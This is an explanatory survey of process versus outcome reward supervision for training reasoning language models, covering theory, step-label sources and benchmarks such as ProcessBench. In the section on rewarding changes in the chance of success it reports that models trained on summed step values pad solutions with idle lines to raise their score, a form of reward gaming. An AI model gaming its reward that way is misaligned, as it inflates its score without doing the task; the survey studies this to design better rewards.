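When solutions share steps, their total scores can be used to work out how much more one step is worth than its alternative. Suppose a solver can open with P or Q, which lead to the same position, and then finish with Y or Z, and each solution's score is the sum of its step rewards. P then Y scores 0.9, P then Z scores 0.5, and Q then Y scores 0.6. Y is therefore worth 0.4 more than Z, and P is worth 0.3 more than Q, so Q then Z should score 0.2 even though nobody has tried it. The 0.9 can't be split between P and Y using the totals alone, but choosing between solutions doesn't require the split, because subtracting 0.1 from each opening's reward and adding 0.1 to each finish's reward leaves every total unchanged.

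The main theorem limits how far the fitted rewards can mislead. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any policy π:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C(π, π₀) × ln(M/δ) / N )

- π₀ is the policy that wrote the solutions in the data, and π is a policy that training might produce.
- J(π) is the average true score of π's solutions, and Ĵ(π) is their average score according to the fitted step rewards.
- H is the number of steps in a solution.
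- C(π, π₀) measures how well the data cover the steps that π takes. A higher number means worse coverage.
- M is the number of candidate reward functions that the fit chooses from.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails.
- N is the number of solutions in the data.
- The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times".

Halving the error takes four times as many solutions. Doubling the number of steps, H, takes eight times as many if coverage stays the same. This growth is polynomial (a fixed power of H), whereas earlier analyses had suggested exponential growth.

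Those analyses measured coverage over whole solutions. Suppose a task has ten stages with two options at each, and the situation at each stage doesn't depend on earlier choices. The data come from random choices, while π always takes the better option. State-action coverage is the largest ratio of how often π takes a given step in a given situation to how often that step and situation appear in the data, which here is 2. Trajectory coverage is the same measure for complete solutions. π's exact sequence appears in the data only once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio is 1,024. With 30 stages, the ratio is still 2 for steps but about a billion for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues proved that state-action coverage is enough, even when the data contain only totals.

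The proof addresses the worry that the fitted rewards might be too high early in a solution and too low later, so that the errors cancel in the data but not under a new policy. But if many solutions pass through the same position and then continue independently of how they got there, the errors would have to cancel for every combination of opening and finish. That can happen only if the errors are nearly constant across openings and nearly constant across finishes, as with the 0.1 moved from openings to finishes.

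"No harder" still allows a large difference in how many solutions are needed. When Jia and colleagues adapted an existing step-reward algorithm to use total rewards, the number of solutions their guarantee requires grew by a factor of the number of steps cubed, which is 1,000 for ten steps. These guarantees cover the worst case, so the real difference may be much smaller.

The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards, that the true reward function is among the M candidates, and that the solutions are independent samples from π₀. For the trained policy to be close to the best one, the data must also cover the steps of every policy that training might choose, although a more cautious version of the method needs data covering only the best policy's steps.

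Models in reinforcement learning usually gather new data as they train. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied this case and found a similar near-equivalence when good coverage is possible. But in some tasks with only two steps, a learner with step rewards needs a number of attempts that grows roughly as d², where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function, while a learner with only total rewards needs a number that grows exponentially in d. The learner can't rely on coverage in these tasks, so it has to use the structure of the reward function, which is much harder to recover from totals.

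Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting step rewards first and exploring afterwards. A wrong fit can lead the learner to keep visiting states that provide no evidence against it, so their method fits the rewards and the policy's values together.

### Right answers with wrong steps

If step rewards must add up to the outcome, trace errors can't lower a solution's total. The solution with the false equation "5x = 6x + 14" gets a total of 1, just like a solution without errors, so a least-squares fit uses 1 as the target sum for both. If a teacher wanted to deduct half a point for the false equation, the total should be 0.5, but the answer check would still give 1. Adding more solutions can't fix this, because the same check scores all of them.

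The theorem compares two ways of learning the same goal, whereas raters who mark false lines are often adding a goal. Uesato and colleagues' trace-error measurements concern that added goal. Jia and colleagues say one attraction of step feedback is that it can correct a model that makes mistakes on the way to a right answer, but their equivalence result doesn't cover that use.

### Rewarding changes in the chance of success

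In their other main result, on rewards computed from rollouts, Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best.

The reason is easy to see when each step simply adds text. Let V₀ be the chance that rollouts succeed from the problem alone, V₁ the chance after the first step, and so on. At the end of an n-step solution, Vₙ is the outcome itself, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each step's advantage is the change it makes, so the advantages of the whole solution add up to:

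(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

This is a telescoping sum, because every term in the middle cancels. V₀ is the same for every solution to the problem, so the policy with the highest average total is the one that gets the most right answers.

The rollouts can come from any fixed policy, even one much weaker than the model being trained. Jia and colleagues write the general result as J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ), where μ is the policy that produces the rollouts and J_A(π) is π's average total reward when μ's advantages are used as the rewards. The equation also holds on average when steps have random outcomes, as some tool calls do.

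Step values, by contrast, don't cancel when added. Suppose the fraction problem starts with a 0.5 chance of success, and setting up the equation raises it to 0.7. As before, expanding the bracket correctly (step A) raises it to 0.9, while noting that x is even (step C) leaves it at 0.7, no matter how many times the model repeats it.

| Solution | Step values | Sum of values | Advantages | Sum of advantages |
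|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, A, right answer | 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 2.6 | +0.2, +0.2, +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Set-up, C, A, right answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 3.3 | +0.2, 0, +0.2, +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Set-up, C three times, wrong answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 2.8 | +0.2, 0, 0, 0, −0.7 | −0.5 |

A model that maximizes the sum of values gains 0.7 each time it writes an idle line. Three idle lines and a wrong answer even score higher than a short correct solution. Researchers have seen this kind of padding in real training runs. If the model maximizes the sum of advantages instead, an idle line adds nothing to its score.

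Fixing the length of a solution doesn't remove the problem. Jia and colleagues give an example with exactly two moves. The first move leads to room B, where the best second move earns 1, or to room C, where it earns 2/3. The rollout policy earns only 0 in B and 1/2 in C, so those are the values of the first move to each room. Adding the value of the best second move gives 1 for the route through B and 7/6 for the route through C. Training on values therefore leads the model to C, where it earns 2/3 instead of the 1 it could have earned in B. Training on advantages gives totals of 1 and 2/3, which match the true rewards.

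The problem comes from adding values across the steps of a solution. Value and advantage give the same ranking of alternative next steps from the same prefix, because they differ only by the value of the prefix, which is the same for all of them.

The result also does not show whether advantages speed up learning. If the rollout policy never succeeds from an unfinished solution, every advantage before the final step is zero, and the feedback is the same as outcome supervision. Advantages also do not remove trace errors. If the false equation lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4 and the second sign error then produces the right answer, the advantages of those two steps are −0.3 and +0.6. With the set-up's +0.2, the total is still +0.5.

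### How far back a verdict reaches

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about long solutions. The paper treats reasoning like a production line with one inspection at the end. Later steps blur the difference between a good early step and a bad one, since a model may repair a mistake or spoil good work. To tell from final outcomes whether step t was good or bad, a learner needs at least this many solutions:

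n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

Here H − t is the number of steps still to come, and Δ² measures how different the two cases are immediately after step t. The contraction rate η is the largest share of that difference that can remain after each later step. The tolerated error ε is the chance of calling a good step bad plus the chance of calling a bad step good. Because η is below 1, the required number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of steps still to come.

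Solving the formula for distance gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which n verdicts can identify a bad step. It is roughly ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η). With a million solutions and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of solutions at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a model never repairs a mistake and gets each later step right 99% of the time. With 100 steps to go, it succeeds 37% of the time after a good step and never after a bad one, so a handful of attempts will usually tell good steps from bad ones. With 1,000 steps to go, even a good step leads to success only once in about 23,000 attempts, so nearly every answer is marked wrong whether the step was good or bad.

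Emadi proposes checking some of the intermediate steps. The hardest step to judge is the one furthest from its next check, so evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally. In a 60-step solution with η = 0.7, a check at the midpoint reduces the exponential factor from about 2 billion to about 44,000. So even in this analysis, a model may not need feedback on every step.

Sampling more solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does, helps less if their outcomes are correlated. On grade-school problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 and found that 16 attempts were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. This correlation matters more for conclusions about problems in general, because all 16 attempts share one problem's difficulty, than for conclusions about a particular prefix. Once the prefix and the model are fixed, separate random samples are independent, so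 16 rollouts give 16 independent pieces of evidence about that prefix.

The paper tests its decay formula only in simulations with known contraction rates. In one with η = 0.7, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to chance at about 23 steps from the end, close to the predicted limit of 26. Its experiments with language models tested other parts of the theory, so they don't show how quickly the signal fades in real reasoning.

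### Why the two theories disagree

Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply here because coverage gets exponentially worse in long chains where any step may fail. Suppose the model that wrote the data gets each step right 90% of the time and never repairs mistakes. Only about 0.5% of its solutions are still free of errors after 50 steps. A perfect policy's solutions always are, so the coverage ratio is at least 194, and after 100 steps it is nearly 38,000. At ratios this large, the bound in Jia and colleagues' theorem is too loose to be useful.

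This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that coverage is equally poor when learning from step rewards. Emadi asks the narrower question of whether we can tell from outcomes if a particular step was good. A reliable step label provides that information directly.

The two analyses also treat the reward differently. Emadi considers tasks in which every step must be correct, so the outcome is the product of the step labels. With 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, 99 steps are right on average, but the whole solution is right only 37% of the time. Jia and colleagues' analysis requires the outcome to be the sum of the step rewards. Those rewards don't have to be correctness labels, so a right-or-wrong outcome can always be written as a sum by putting the whole reward on the last step.

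Emadi's bound also assumes that texts can be grouped into abstract states, such as "on track" and "fatal error", so that the next state depends only on the current one, and that every step loses some of the signal. It further assumes that the test uses only the outcomes of solutions from one fixed policy, although a learner can usually read the steps as well. A model that has learned to recognise an algebra slip in short solutions may recognise the same slip at the start of a long one, where the final verdict would have given it very little information.

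### Which assumptions hold for language models

The telescoping argument fits language models best because the sum is exact for written reasoning. In practice, however, the advantages are estimates from a limited number of rollouts, and errors in these estimates can change which policy looks best.

Coverage is the weakest part of Jia and colleagues' case. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that reach "5x = 2(3x − 7)" by different routes are in different states. The last state contains the entire solution, so covering every step means covering every solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO. In the example with openings P and Q, the score for P then Z would formally provide no evidence about Q then Z. A neural network probably treats the two as similar, because it generalises between texts with similar content, but the theorem doesn't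 measure how much this helps. It also can't establish whether the network can represent the true reward function.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any performance gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. That is plausible for language models, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because its coverage condition is very hard for them to meet.

Emadi's analysis also keeps the policy fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps changing. In the example with 1,000 steps to go, raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success after a good step from about 0.004% to 37%. Verdicts on final answers therefore become much more informative about early steps as the model gets better at later ones. Training can work backwards from steps near the answer, or start with shorter problems, and avoid much of the exponential growth in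 the number of attempts needed. This doesn't help if the model never succeeds at all.

How closely the outcome depends on the steps varies by task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If the correctness of the steps almost determines the outcome, and the model couldn't already predict the outcome before reasoning, then reasoning that predicts the outcome well must contain information about the steps. In mathematics, the steps usually do determine the outcome this closely, which fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that an ORM learned to judge steps without step labels. The argument is weaker for tasks in which good steps often fail or bad ones often succeed, such as a search that finds the right page by luck.

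## Where do step labels come from, and what do they get wrong?

The theoretical case for step feedback assumes that reliable step labels are available. Researchers get step labels from human readers, rollouts, other language models or checking programs, or infer them from final answers. Labels from these sources don't all measure the same thing, and they contain different kinds of errors.

### Human readers

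The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built to train their PRM. Labellers marked each line positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

For nearly all of the data, labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. This kept the cost down and avoided the question of how to label a valid step that follows from an error, which has no clear answer. For example, a solver who writes "5x = 6x − 7" and then "x = 7" has done the second step correctly, but from a false equation.

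The labelling instructions reserve the neutral label for steps like C, but elsewhere the paper uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or one that is technically valid but a poor idea.

Lightman and colleagues selected solutions for labelling over ten rounds, because random ones would have wasted much of the labellers' time on obvious mistakes. In each round, they ranked new solutions with their latest PRM and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, since the PRM was certainly mistaken about at least one step in each. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels. Only 13% of the solutions labelled this way were correct, although 74% of the individual steps were.

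In the smaller experiment that showed a 2.6-fold saving in data, convincing wrong solutions made up 80% of the selected data. Also retraining the selecting model between rounds made the process unstable and produced PRMs that were no better, so the benefit of this retraining is unproven.

Before joining the main phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Every round included more test questions, and the team removed labellers whose quality slipped. The full collection has about 1.09 million labels. The team excluded about a quarter of these from training because they belonged to test questions or the labeller couldn't finish the task. In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative next steps.

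### Where experts disagree

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test made up of 3,400 solutions to harder problems. Readers with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution with the position of its first error or as free of errors. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of these models then re-divided them all into steps of similar size.

Three experts read each solution considered for ProcessBench. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed, even though the experts had reference solutions. The team had provided these after finding that readers hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. Among the wrong solutions to Olympiad-level problems that stayed in the test, the first three experts agreed on only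 about half. ProcessBench therefore leaves out the cases on which experts are most divided, which may include the hardest ones.

The expert labels also show how often a right answer hides a wrong step:

| Source of problems | Level | Correct answers with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

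These rates are for open models from 2024. They matter for any labelling method that relies on final answers, because on the hardest problems about half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

ProcessBench scores a model by its F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact position of the first error, and the other is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A model that accepts every solution gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its F1 is 0.

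Expert labels are scarcer outside mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected expert-checked errors in long answers about medicine, science, coding, mathematics and the artificial language Lojban. They describe such labels as expensive and slow to produce, and leave open whether a model trained to judge mathematical steps can find errors in subjects like medicine or law, where reasoning is less regular.

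### Rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* replaced the human reader with rollouts from each step. The label can be the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer or a yes-or-no version of it. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem by way of step B, and eight rollouts continue from each line, with these invented results:

| Line | Rollouts that reach 14 | Share | Label if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
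| The denominator is 3x − 7 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | Correct |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | Correct |
| x = 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

One rollout fixed the mistake by doubling the 7, so the yes-or-no label marks the line with the mistake as correct and the next line as wrong.

A typical rollout error is to pass a wrong step because later text repairs it. If a step has a true value of 0.1, meaning each rollout from it has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 57%. For the false equation "5x = 6x + 14", which has a value of 0.4, that chance is 98%.

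The opposite error occurs when a step is valid but the model is too weak to finish the solution from there. If rollouts from a valid step on a hard problem succeed only 5% of the time, all eight will fail in about two cases out of three, and the step will be labeled wrong. Sampling more rollouts makes this error less common but the other one more common. With 64 rollouts, the valid step is labeled wrong only 4% of the time, but step B is labeled correct 99.9% of the time.

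Requiring more successful rollouts before labeling a step correct doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, who objected to training PRMs on rollout values, tried every threshold from one success in eight to seven in eight. Their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, probably because a strict threshold rejects more valid steps on hard problems.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead divide the value after each step by the value before it. They accept the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. Step B lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.14, so it fails. Step C passes because it leaves the value at 0.7. A valid step on a hard problem also passes if the chance of success stays at 5%. To estimate small values more reliably, the team uses 128 rollouts per step on hard problems and 32 on easy ones.

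The ratio is closely related to the advantage, which is the difference between the two values. Both measure whether a step helps a particular model, so a true statement can still fail if it leads the model in an unpromising direction. A stricter rule that accepted only steps that raised the value worked poorly. This makes sense because many valid steps leave the chance of success unchanged, and random variation would make about half of them appear to lower it.

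### Searching for the first error

Rollouts cost less than human labeling but still require many completions. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80. OmegaPRM, which the survey by Zheng and colleagues describes as a divide-and-conquer tree search, reduces this number by searching only for the first error.

The method uses binary search to find the first error. In the five-line solution above, the final answer is wrong, so the search starts at the middle line, "5x = 2(3x − 7)". Some rollouts succeed from there, so the error must come later. The search then tests "5x = 6x − 7". If every rollout from this line fails, it is the first error. Otherwise, the error must be in the last line. The search needs two batches of rollouts instead of five, and a 32-step solution would need five batches instead of 32.

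The saving depends on each batch of rollouts sending the search to the correct half of the solution. If all eight rollouts from the valid middle line happened to fail, the search would move to the first half and never test the line with the mistake.

### Models as judges

A language model can also read a solution and judge each step directly. Its labels, like a human reader's, are meant to measure validity, and they don't require rollouts. Zhang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge the same 860,000 solutions they had labelled with rollouts. They then trained otherwise similar PRMs on each set of labels and on two public datasets.

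| Source of labels | Solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The human labels gave the best F1 with the least data, but they cover different solutions, chosen because they were hard to judge, and that choice may explain part of the result.

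The team's rollout-trained PRM also flagged errors in 59% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 3% for the judge-trained PRM. One would expect this if failed rollouts had caused many valid steps to be labeled incorrect. By contrast, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 94% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 7% of the flawed ones.

The three PRMs with the highest F1 scores rank in nearly the opposite order in the last column, and none of the PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. A program grades the chosen solution by its final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for accepting a right answer with bad reasoning. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 1.2% and the PRM trained on human labels in 28.2%. Researchers who tune a PRM only on its ability to choose right answers may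 therefore end up with something close to an ORM. Several published PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final line, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The Qwen team also used rollouts and a judge to check each other, keeping only solutions for which both methods put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered the same way, the team's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 and its 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 78.3. However, the filter probably removes many mistakes that a model can easily repair, because a careful judge and a set of rollouts disagree about them.

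Some PRMs generate reasoning before they score a step. GenPRM writes an analysis of each step and a short program to test it, runs the program, and uses the result when scoring the step. Its training data came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues discarded about 51% of the candidate solutions because the model judge's labels disagreed with the rollout ratios, which left 23,000 examples.

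A PRM of this kind can check a step several times and average the verdicts. With repeated checks, a 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on ProcessBench. This approach needs less labelling but more computation in use, because the model writes a new analysis for every check.

### Programs and formal proofs

A program can check some steps more reliably than a model can. It can test whether 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 14 by substituting x = 1, which gives −8 on both sides. Step B's version, 6x − 7, gives −1, so that expansion is wrong. This method checks only the algebra, so a solution that began with a denominator of 7x − 3 because of a misreading of the question could pass every such test.

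GroundedPRM, a method from October 2025, combines checks by an external tool with evidence from rollouts. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) proposes verifiable process reward models for structured reasoning, which extend automatic verification from results to steps. Such checks suit tasks with explicit rules about which steps are allowed, but they are much harder to write for an open-ended argument, where a step may be an analogy or a judgement about which evidence matters.

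Formal proof is the extreme case because checking the outcome and checking the process are the same thing. A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle is a program that checks every inference in a proof written in its own language and accepts the proof only if all of them are valid, so an accepted proof can't contain a trace error.

The guarantee applies only to the formal statement. If someone translated the original problem wrongly, a flawless proof may answer a different question. A proof assistant also doesn't measure progress, so it will accept valid lines that don't help finish the proof. But when a check fails, the proof assistant reports where, which provides a step label without a human reader. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, FOVER uses formal tools this way to produce training data for PRMs.

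### Step scores from final answers alone

The cheapest approach uses no step labels at all. An implicit PRM starts with two copies of a language model, trains one on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, and leaves the other unchanged as a reference. The score of a step is:

step score = β × Σ log( p_trained(token) / p_reference(token) )

The sum runs over the tokens in the step, and β is a scaling constant. A step scores well if training has made its tokens more probable. The step scores add up to the solution's score, and training adjusts that total to predict whether the final answer is right. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, uses these implicit scores as rewards. It can keep updating its scorer during training because labeling new solutions only requires checking their final answers.

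Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that adding scores spreads the blame for a wrong answer over every step, including the correct ones. Their alternative assumes that a solution is only as good as its worst step. For each step t, a model estimates the probability pₜ that an error has occurred by that point. The estimate for the whole solution is a weighted average:

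P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α gives most of the weight to the highest probabilities. For example, with estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, the solution's error probability is 0.87, while a plain average would give 0.37. Using only the highest estimate failed in practice because the last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model learned to judge only that prefix and gave meaningless scores to the rest.

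The team trained several kinds of PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model and the public *Math-Shepherd* solutions:

| Method | Uses rollouts | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rollout labels | Yes | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | Yes | 30.8 |
| Implicit PRM | No | 32.5 |
| PQM, which learns to rank steps by value | Yes | 38.1 |
| Weakest link | No | 40.2 |

On this dataset, spending extra computation on rollouts didn't reliably produce models that were better at evaluating steps than training on final answers alone. The weakest-link method's lead over PQM is small, and the team chose α using one of the four parts of ProcessBench. All the scores are far below the 56.5 the Qwen team got with human labels, although the training data differ.

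A second experiment helps explain the gap. The researchers reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, marking whether it contained an error. A PRM trained on these solution labels with the weakest-link method came close to one trained on the full step labels. This suggests that a model can largely work out where the errors are if the solution labels are accurate. Labels based on final answers are less accurate because of trace errors.

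Real step labels still have an advantage. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. Qwen's PRM, which had much more step-level training data, had the best overall result in the paper's comparison.

### How well current models find errors

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares PRMs and general models on ProcessBench. Its own 14-billion-parameter PRM has the highest F1 of the PRMs listed, 75.8, but the list omits Qwen's older 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a PRM, scored 87.9. All the general models in the comparison date from 2024, so it doesn't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. For now, the main advantage of a dedicated PRM is probably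 that it costs less to run.

Judging the work of tool-using agents may be harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with thinking turned on, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time. With thinking turned off, the figures were 78.3% and 55.0%. To identify the first error, a judge must also accept every step before it, so a single earlier false alarm makes its answer wrong.

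### When reasoning corrects itself

The solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, and the benchmark assumes that a solution does not recover after a mistake. Recent reasoning models write much longer solutions and often go back to correct mistakes. A model might write "5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7", check the answer and get 7/14 instead of 2/5, then go back, double the 7, and finish with x = 14.

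The first error in this solution is easy to find, but a label that stops there leaves out the check and the repair that follow. A PRM trained on such labels gets no examples of how to score those steps. If it also gave the repair a low score, the product or lowest-score rule could rank this solution below one that left the same mistake uncorrected.

Rollout labels may mark a wrong line as correct if the model often corrects the error later. The label is then wrong about the line's validity but a reasonable estimate of whether the model will succeed. A line that tries out an idea and then rejects it raises the same problem, because the idea may be wrong even though testing it was sensible.

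GPRM addresses this by judging each step using the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them, and everything that follows. In the team's analysis, a version without the later steps put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, often because it labeled a useful detour as an error. Adding the later steps reduced this to 15.7%. On ProcessBench, removing them lowered the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter version from 72.3 to 56.3. Some of the benefit may come simply from seeing how the solution ends.

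Reading ahead requires little extra computation when the solution is already finished. During a step-by-step search, however, the model has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it, which increased the number of tokens by 72%.

A mistake can also look reasonable until later steps expose it. Suppose a model takes "the fraction equals 2/5" to mean that the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 5. The contradiction appears only when 3 × 2 − 7 comes out as −1. A checker that reads the steps in order may mark the calculation as wrong, although the error was in the interpretation.

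*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing such mistakes to their source. The method checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next one. Where the two checks disagree, it divides the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. It then shortlists up to five possible sources, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

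On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the method changed F1 by between −0.2 and +1.1 points compared with a forward-only checker, depending on the underlying model. The effect was larger on medical reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, where the method located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors but also rejected 2 to 11 points more of the sound solutions. In a structured arithmetic task, it was slightly worse than the forward-only checker on the smallest problems and about 10 points better on the largest, where a mistake could spread through more steps before it became visible.

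## What does comparing a step with its alternatives show?

A step's rollout score depends on the problem and the earlier steps as well as on the step itself. An excellent step in a hard problem may score worse than a merely sensible step in an easy one. Sibling steps share the problem and all the earlier steps, so any difference between their scores must come from the steps themselves. *SIGMA* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a step only with its siblings for this reason.

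### Why the prefix cancels

A step's advantage is its value minus the value of the prefix, so its value can be written as Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). For two siblings a and b:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = [V(s) + A(s, a)] − [V(s) + A(s, b)] = A(s, a) − A(s, b)

V(s) reflects everything the siblings share, including the difficulty of the problem and any earlier mistakes. It cancels when siblings are compared, so ranking them doesn't require estimating it.

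Suppose eight rollouts continue from each of the three steps that could follow "5x = 2(3x − 7)". The mean of the three estimated values is 0.583.

| Next step | Rollouts that reach 14 | Estimated value | Value minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5x = 6x − 14 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.29 |
| C: so x is even | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.17 |
| B: 5x = 6x − 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.46 |

This mean counts each sibling once. If the model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the weighted mean is 0.70, and C's advantage falls from +0.17 to +0.05. The gaps between siblings don't change, so A is still 0.125 ahead of C.

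Now suppose a prefix from an easier problem has a value of 0.95, and the next step lowers it to 0.90. This step has a higher value than A, but it made success less likely and was worse than the model's average next step from that prefix. A model that learned to prefer this step to A would be learning to prefer easy problems.

Setlur and colleagues describe a similar problem in beam search. In their example, a search that ranks steps by value keeps one that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that started from a weaker prefix but raised the chance by 0.20. The step with the higher value is still more likely to succeed if the model continues as usual, so they add the advantage to the value instead of using the advantage alone. With Google's Gemma models, beam search guided by the combined score needed about an eighth as much computation as search guided by value alone.

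A scorer can predict values well overall and still be poor at comparing alternative next steps. *VinePPO* (2024) tested this on value networks, which learn during reinforcement learning to predict the value of each prefix. The networks explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which normally indicates good training. The researchers then sampled five next steps from the same prefix and ran 256 rollouts from each to find the best one. For most of training, the network picked the best step about as often as random guessing would. Estimates from a small number of new rollouts did much better. A likely reason is that much of the variation in value comes from differences in problem difficulty, so a network can predict it without learning to compare steps within a problem.

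### How large a gap has to be

Rollouts are random, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the same procedure could give a different count of successes. If a step's true value is p, the estimate from n rollouts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two siblings add, so the standard error of the gap between A and C is about:

√(0.875 × 0.125 / 8 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.19

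The gap between A and B is 0.75, more than four times its standard error of 0.17. The gap between A and C is only 0.125, so these rollouts are very weak evidence about whether A is better than C. Each step would need about 76 rollouts for that gap to reach two standard errors.

Even a fairly large true difference can be hard to detect. If the true values of A and C are 0.90 and 0.70, eight rollouts per step will put C ahead about 8% of the time and produce a tie another 15% of the time. A training method that uses every observed gap will therefore get some comparisons backwards, so it makes sense to ignore small gaps.

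### Training a verifier on siblings

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, used sibling comparisons to train a scorer called Tree-PLV. They built its training data as follows:

1. The model samples several possible next steps from the current prefix.
2. It continues each step eight times. The step's reward is the share of these rollouts that reach the correct answer.
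3. The step with the highest reward joins the prefix, and the process repeats until the solution ends.
4. At each branching point, the software pairs up siblings whose rewards differ by at least 0.375, or three rollouts out of eight.
5. It completes the better step with one of its successful rollouts and the worse step with one of its failed rollouts.

Each pair therefore consists of two full solutions with the same opening. In the fraction problem, the software would keep the pairs A–B and C–B and discard A–C. With eight rollouts per step, the standard error of a gap is at most 0.25, and the margin of 0.375 is 1.5 times that maximum.

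The scorer learns from the pairs through a ranking loss:

L = −Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺₁…ᵢ) − r(x, y⁻₁…ᵢ) ), summed over steps i = d to n

- x is the problem, y⁺ is the preferred solution and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- d is the step at which the two solutions diverge, and n is the last step.
- r is the scorer's output after it has read the solution up to step i.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability.

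A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the scorer rates both solutions equally at that step, 0.13 if it rates the preferred solution two points higher, and 2.13 if it rates the preferred solution two points lower. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a loss of this kind indicates which of two outputs should score higher, not whether either is good.

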